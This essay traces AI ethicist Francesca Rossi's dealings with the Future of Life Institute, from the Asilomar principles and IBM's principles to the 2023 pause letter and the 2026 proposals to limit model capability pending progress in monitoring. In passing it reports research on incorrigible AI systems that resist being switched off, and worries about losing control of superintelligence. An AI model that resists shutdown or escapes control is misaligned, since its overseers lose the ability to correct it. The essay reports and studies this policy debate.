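Rossi also told Conn that in Puerto Rico, two years earlier, "the discussion was not happening around these issues". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the 2015 programme, which she had helped to organise, had sessions on the economy, on an intelligence explosion, and on law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute's questions for these sessions included whether "friendly AI" was feasible and how to ensure that autonomous systems "do what we want", which is another way of describing value alignment. Joshua Greene, later a partner on her grant, gave one of the talks on law and ethics. Of the four subjects she raised with Conn, only privacy is missing from the programme.

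She may have been thinking of how far the discussion had progressed. She added that in 2015 "we could not have done that kind of effort with the principles". This is plausible, since the first conference was meant to identify research directions, and by the second, grant recipients had begun research and spent two days presenting it.

### IBM's principles of the same month

On 17 January, nine days before FLI published the interview, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, announced the company's own "principles for the cognitive era" at Davos (Fortune, 2017). "Cognitive" was her preferred word for AI. The principles had three headings, purpose, transparency and skills. IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, which contains the text, overlaps with the Asilomar list in places.

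| Subject | Asilomar AI Principles | IBM's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI | AI augments human intelligence and remains within human control |
| Openness | People can find out why a system caused harm | IBM discloses when and why it uses AI, the main sources of data and expertise, and its training methods |
| Data | People control the data they generate | Clients own their business models and intellectual property, and IBM helps to protect their data |
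| Economic gains | All of humanity shares them | IBM helps students, workers and citizens to gain skills |
| Future capabilities | Avoid strong assumptions about upper limits | AI "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" |
| Catastrophic risk, self-improving systems, superintelligence | One principle on each | Not mentioned |

IBM was more specific about openness and made promises about its own conduct, whereas the Asilomar signatories mostly wrote about what AI developers in general should do. But IBM left out value alignment, weapons and long-term risks. Its statement about agency is also hard to reconcile with the Asilomar principle of capability caution. Consciousness is arguably not a capability, but the power to act independently surely is, and IBM said its position rested on "science".

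Three of Rossi's four answers resemble IBM's text. She read capability caution as a case for augmenting people, shared prosperity as a case for skills, and privacy as a matter of how companies treat their clients' data. It is hard to tell how much of this was IBM's view and how much was hers. Her grant proposal, written before IBM's principles, was already about people and machines deciding together, so augmentation would have suited her anyway. She did not repeat IBM's claim that AI will never have independent agency, and value alignment, the principle she cared about most, has no counterpart in IBM's text.

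### Vague, unenforced and written by invitation

Critics of the Asilomar principles usually say that a select group wrote them, that they are vague, and that nobody has to obey them. Gizmodo pointed out in 2017 that there was no provision for enforcing or updating them, so a developer could violate them without consequences.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, made the argument most fully. They compared the 2017 conference with a 1975 conference at the same site, where about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. In their view, such meetings let the people who develop a technology define its problems before the public has a say. Paul Berg, who led the 1975 effort, later warned that the approach would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. Many guests at the 2017 conference worked for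 Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM or OpenAI. Blue and Hogan also argued that FLI's concern with the distant future drew attention away from present harms, and they found gaps in the text. The privacy principle, for example, covers data people generate but not data others collect about them.

They wrote that over 1,000 people attended, but FLI's list has about 160 names, which helps their case that the group was select. They also wrongly counted Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, among those absent, although she is in the group photograph. Their point about present harms is weaker, since thirteen of the 23 principles are about ethics and values, and signatories such as Rossi, Walsh and Weld were mainly concerned with the present.

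FLI's Anthony Aguirre had already defended the vagueness. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo about the call for beneficial intelligence, because at that stage it mattered that developers thought about benefit at all. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, argued that norms can work without legal force. He said the United States never signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but abided by the ban because breaking it would hurt the country politically.

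Lin's comparison makes the principles look better than they are, because it is fairly easy to tell whether an army has laid mines and much harder to tell whether a company has made "strong assumptions" about future AI. Lin himself complained that people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are. Aguirre's defence also has a weakness. If Rossi, Weld and Yampolskiy could all sign the same sentence and mean such different things by it, we can infer little from their signatures about what any of them would do.

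### Where the two communities met

Rossi was also building other places where people from AI safety and AI ethics could work together. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to develop best practices and improve public understanding. Each company would have a representative on its ten-member board, according to Fortune (2016). Rossi represented IBM in the partnership, according to her biography there, and IBM's 2020 profile of her says she led the company's efforts as a founding member. Aguirre found the partnership hopeful because the benefits of belonging might make up for what rival companies lose by sharing information.

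FLI also funded a Hastings Center project that led to the report *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist who had sat with Rossi on the ethics panel at Asilomar, edited the report, and Rossi, Russell and Selman contributed to it.

The best example is the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held in New Orleans in February 2018. Rossi was on its steering committee and was one of four programme chairs. She was responsible for AI, and the others for jobs, law and philosophy. The programme guide lists FLI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and IBM among the sponsors (AAAI/ACM, 2018). In an hour-long session on value alignment, Rossi's team presented a paper on preferences and ethical principles, and Ryan Carey presented one on incorrigible systems, which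 resist being switched off. The next session was on bias and fairness.

The opening panel was titled "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", but its description was about value alignment, data handling and bias, regulation, and lost jobs. Rossi had raised much the same present-day concerns with Conn a year earlier.

The conference sold out, and more than 300 people came. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who both presented work there, called it a resounding success in the newsletter *AI Matters* (2018). They also found the papers "all over the place", with interesting results on many problems but "often with little connection to each other".

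## Where did Rossi and the institute come to disagree?

Rossi and FLI disagreed publicly in the spring of 2023. FLI published a letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and Rossi signed a different letter that did not ask for a pause. Since then she has argued for regulating how people use AI, while FLI has moved towards supporting limits on how capable AI can be. In November 2026 she said that slowing AI worldwide was impossible, in the same weeks that leading companies were proposing ways to do it.

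### Two letters in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This would shift the burden of proof to developers from critics, who before 2023 had mostly had to show that a system was dangerous.

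This went much further than the mild open letter of 2015, whose signatories asked nobody to stop. FLI's supporters now asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be planned for with matching care and resources, and said this was not happening. Rossi had signed that principle, but it does not commit anyone to a pause. A signatory could just as well think "care and resources" meant more research money and better regulation.

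Rossi asked for roughly that next. In early April, AAAI published "Working together on our future with AI", a letter from 19 of its present, past and incoming presidents. Rossi's name comes first, but she was the sitting president and most of the other names follow in reverse order of office, so this does not show that she led the drafting. The signatories spoke for themselves, not their employers.

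They offered what they called "a balanced perspective" and began with the benefits, such as help with thousands of cancer screenings a day and with the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. The dangers they listed were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, help for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. They did not list loss of control, although they encouraged AAAI's members to do more on safety and to study AI's longer-term effects. They asked governments to fund academic research on large models, encourage risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications". They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models.

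FLI would have objected to little of that. In its own letter, FLI also asked for public money for safety research, along with new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm. The two groups differed over whether companies should keep training bigger models while all this was being arranged. The AAAI presidents didn't mention a pause, but they didn't argue against one either, and one of them, Bart Selman, signed both letters. Selman had said in 2015 that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry", so he had moved a good deal closer to FLI than Rossi had.

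By May 2023 the pause letter had 27,565 signatures, and FLI printed a sample of the most prominent, which did not include Rossi. The sample described Selman as a past president of AAAI, so FLI would almost certainly have listed Rossi, the current president, if she had signed. Some people close to her did sign, including Joshua Greene, her partner on the FLI grant, and Grady Booch, an IBM Fellow like her. Booch's signature suggests that IBM did not forbid its staff to sign, though it may have given a software engineer more freedom than its global leader on AI ethics.

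Rossi's reasons at the time are unclear. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that its staff had written the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and that other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. The institute did not mention its advisory board, which had still included Rossi a year earlier.

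In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit, published another statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called in one sentence for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. It is unclear whether Rossi signed, and not signing wouldn't by itself show that she disagreed.

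### Regulating uses instead of models

Rossi set out her alternative in October 2023, when she testified for IBM before Italy's Chamber of Deputies. In her written testimony, *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), she recommended laws that assign risk to applications of AI rather than to the technology itself. Riskier applications would face closer scrutiny. Each party would have its own duties, from those who collect the data and train a general model to those who build a product on it and those who use the product.

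She gave bias as an example, arguing that nobody can properly find or correct it in a general-purpose model because that requires knowing how and where the model will be used. Once a bank has adapted the model to judge loan applications, developers can check whether it treats similar applicants alike.

The argument is persuasive for bias but weaker for dangers that come from a model's capabilities. FLI's FAQ mentions a model for designing medicines that researchers showed in 2022 could also generate new biochemical weapons. A regulator who looked only at the intended application would have seen a useful pharmaceutical tool. Rossi did warn the deputies that malicious or ill-informed people could misuse the technology, but rules for legitimate applications do little to stop someone who intends to break them.

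Rossi accepted that alignment was difficult, telling the deputies it was "an open problem". She mentioned research that combines machine learning with logic and explicit knowledge, an approach close to her own. She wanted developers, users, civil society and lawmakers to identify risks together, and admitted that this might look like slowing technology down, but thought it would get people to the real goal, human progress, faster.

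This was also IBM's policy. Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy and trust officer, had told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. There is therefore reason to suspect a commercial motive. IBM sells AI to businesses, and its watsonx platform, which Rossi cited in her testimony, includes governance tools. A law that makes companies assess the risks of their applications gives them a reason to buy such tools. IBM also benefits from freely available models, which Rossi asked the deputies to support.

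But the motive does not explain everything. IBM was not among the companies training the most powerful models, so a pause would have hurt it less than OpenAI or Google, and might have held back its competitors. Rules on high-risk applications, however, apply to IBM and its customers in banking, health and public administration. Rossi answered that responsible practice is a competitive advantage, conceding that her advice matched the company's interest. Her concern with systems already in use also seems to predate her job, since it shaped her 2015 proposal to FLI.

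### The panel in Cannes

In February 2024, Rossi argued the point with FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, on a panel at the World AI Cannes Festival that also included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist (Wodecki, 2024, *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*). Brakel said that humanity had already decided to handle certain technologies with special care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research.

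Rossi objected to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She said a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI can be applied in many ways. She thought such analogies could be "very frightening" and made sense only if the things compared had enough in common.

She was right that AI as a whole is not like a bomb. It is more like nuclear technology as a whole, which also has many uses, but that comparison does not obviously favour her side. Governments control enriched uranium and the equipment for making it, because a country that has these is already most of the way to a weapon. Brakel's reported example was nuclear research, so her reply about weapons did not fully answer it. Proposals to track the large computing clusters used to train AI rest on a similar idea. The comparison supports them only if a very capable model is dangerous in itself, as enriched uranium is, and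 that is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Rossi and LeCun both accepted regulation of products and deployments but thought that restricting research could make AI less safe. Rossi's reason was that AI research "is a tool to mitigate the risk of AI". This is true of much research, including hers, but the pause letter did not cover research in general. FLI had said that the pause applied only to the few developers able to train models beyond GPT-4, and that it wanted more work on making existing systems safe and interpretable. A very large training run is hard to classify because it is research, in that nobody knows quite what it will produce, and also the main step in making a product. Rossi's distinction between research and products does not settle which rules should apply to it.

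LeCun went much further than she did. He called the nuclear analogy "ridiculous", compared tighter AI rules to the Ottoman ban on the printing press, and said that large, secretive companies were using existential risk to influence governments. Wodecki attributed none of these claims to Rossi.

Brakel answered that FLI was talking about a possible disaster, not a certain one. LeCun had also complained that existential risk drew attention from existing harms, and Brakel replied that it had brought more attention to them. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which dealt with issues such as bias and also set rules for systems above a certain level of computing power. These measures show that governments can regulate both the uses of AI and the models themselves, but they do not show that worry about extinction led governments to regulate the uses.

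### What AI researchers thought in 2025

As AAAI president, Rossi also led a large report on the future of AI research, which the society published in March 2025. In its survey of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). About 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people had a way to control AGI fully. On halting research, Rossi's distance from FLI was common among her colleagues. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and their answers are not necessarily Rossi's own.

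The survey's forecast about scaling should be read in light of when it was made. Near the end of her presidency, Rossi named the rise of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, as one of the biggest changes in the field, according to IBM Research's *How close are we to real AI reasoning?*. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were resolving open problems in mathematics, which few of the respondents would have expected so soon. Sceptics can fairly reply that scaling alone did not achieve this, since much of the gain came from new kinds of training. But the method matters less to a policymaker than the fact that the capability arrived, and the survey gave little warning of that.

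In October 2025 FLI went further, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among the early signatories. It is again unclear whether Rossi signed, but the demand is hard to reconcile with her position, because it would prohibit a level of capability regardless of its intended use.

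The change also weakened one of FLI's earlier arguments. In 2023, FLI had answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It cannot give the same answer for a ban with no end date. Defending such a ban requires either worldwide agreement or the belief that nobody gains by getting there first. FLI holds that belief. Its website promotes *Control Inversion*, a study by its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, with the claim that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If that is right, the first country to build them would lose control along with everyone else.

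FLI still pursues its other causes. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Rossi signed FLI's letter on such weapons in 2015, so she and the institute once wanted much the same thing on this issue.

### Rossi's position in the autumn of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revived the argument in September 2026. Modica (2026), in *Bisogna rallentare l'AI*, quoted his view that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast. Within days, Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) described slowing down as the safety proposal with the widest support among AI companies, but said it would be difficult to carry out voluntarily and without laws. President Trump replied to Amodei that slowing down would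 help China.

In an interview published by the Italian news site Formiche on 7 October, *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* (Covato, 2026), Rossi was asked which risks were already present but underrated. She began with discrimination in employment, credit and healthcare, which can be hard to detect. She then named disinformation and the accompanying loss of confidence in our ability to establish what is true. She thought perhaps the most underrated risk was relying too much on machines, which can weaken people's judgement and ability to learn until the tools "think in our place". Finally, she said that people talk a great deal about how many jobs AI will change and much less about how to train workers and redesign their roles.

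Superintelligence is not on this list, but Covato had asked about risks that exist today, so its absence means little. When the interviewer asked about the rivalry between the United States and China, Rossi herself raised the subject of control, saying that no country wants systems that escape control or that attackers use for large-scale cyberattacks. She saw room for agreement on technical standards, testing methods and the sharing of safety practices, because standards meet practical needs that rival governments have in common.

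This is the closest she has come in recent years to FLI's main concern. In 2017 she had said that alignment needed to be solved at once, but not because of superintelligence. In 2026 she treated uncontrolled systems as something governments already had reason to work together to avoid, though she did not say how likely she thought such systems were.

### Is slowing down impossible?

On 26 November 2026, Rossi spoke in Rome at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. Asked whether it was really possible to slow AI development, as OpenAI and Anthropic had often suggested, she answered, "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," according to Pulcini (2026) in *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile, ma si può integrare la governance* ("Slowing AI development is impossible, but governance can be integrated").

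Zazoom's *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile ma si può integrare la governance* (2026) gives more of her reasoning. She said that some people may agree to slow down and others will not. She also objected that slowing the development of new capabilities means treating it as separate from developing governance.

The remark about people who will not agree is an argument that a slowdown cannot happen, while the remark about governance is an argument that it should not be the aim, even if every country were willing.

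The claim that a slowdown cannot happen is too strong if taken literally. In 2023 FLI cited the biologists of the 1975 Asilomar conference, who had halted certain experiments beforehand. Their example shows that researchers can stop, but they were a small community of mostly academic scientists with little money at stake, so it is a weak guide to a race between rich companies and rival states. More recently, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, at what Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called "a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported. One company's pause is not a global slowdown, and it may only have let others catch up. Still, only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and an agreement between them could slow that work without stopping everyone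 else.

The companies have begun to discuss what such an agreement would look like. Four days before Rossi spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits using perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report its logarithm, the "loss", which OpenAI measures on private computer code kept out of training. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to resolve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not go below a first agreed level until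 their methods of monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, after Rossi's remarks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

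Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with objections that give Rossi some support. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. A limit on loss would also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies could stay within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan thought this might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief gives his example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan did not conclude that limits were hopeless, and he suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a check that neither OpenAI essay included.

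So Rossi has a strong case if she means that a slowdown would be hard to agree on and harder to verify, especially while the American president opposes one. But she has not shown that a slowdown is impossible, and her own remarks in October weaken that claim, because countries that can agree on how to test AI systems would have part of what they need to enforce a limit. Agreeing on tests is much easier than agreeing on a limit, though, since it does not require anyone to give up a lead.

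Her other argument, that capabilities and governance should develop together, is less opposed to the companies' plans than the headline suggests. Pachocki's proposal also links the two, by making the next increase in capability depend on progress in monitoring. If Rossi wants governance to be a real part of development, developers will presumably sometimes have to wait for it. Her reported remarks leave open whether she would want them to.
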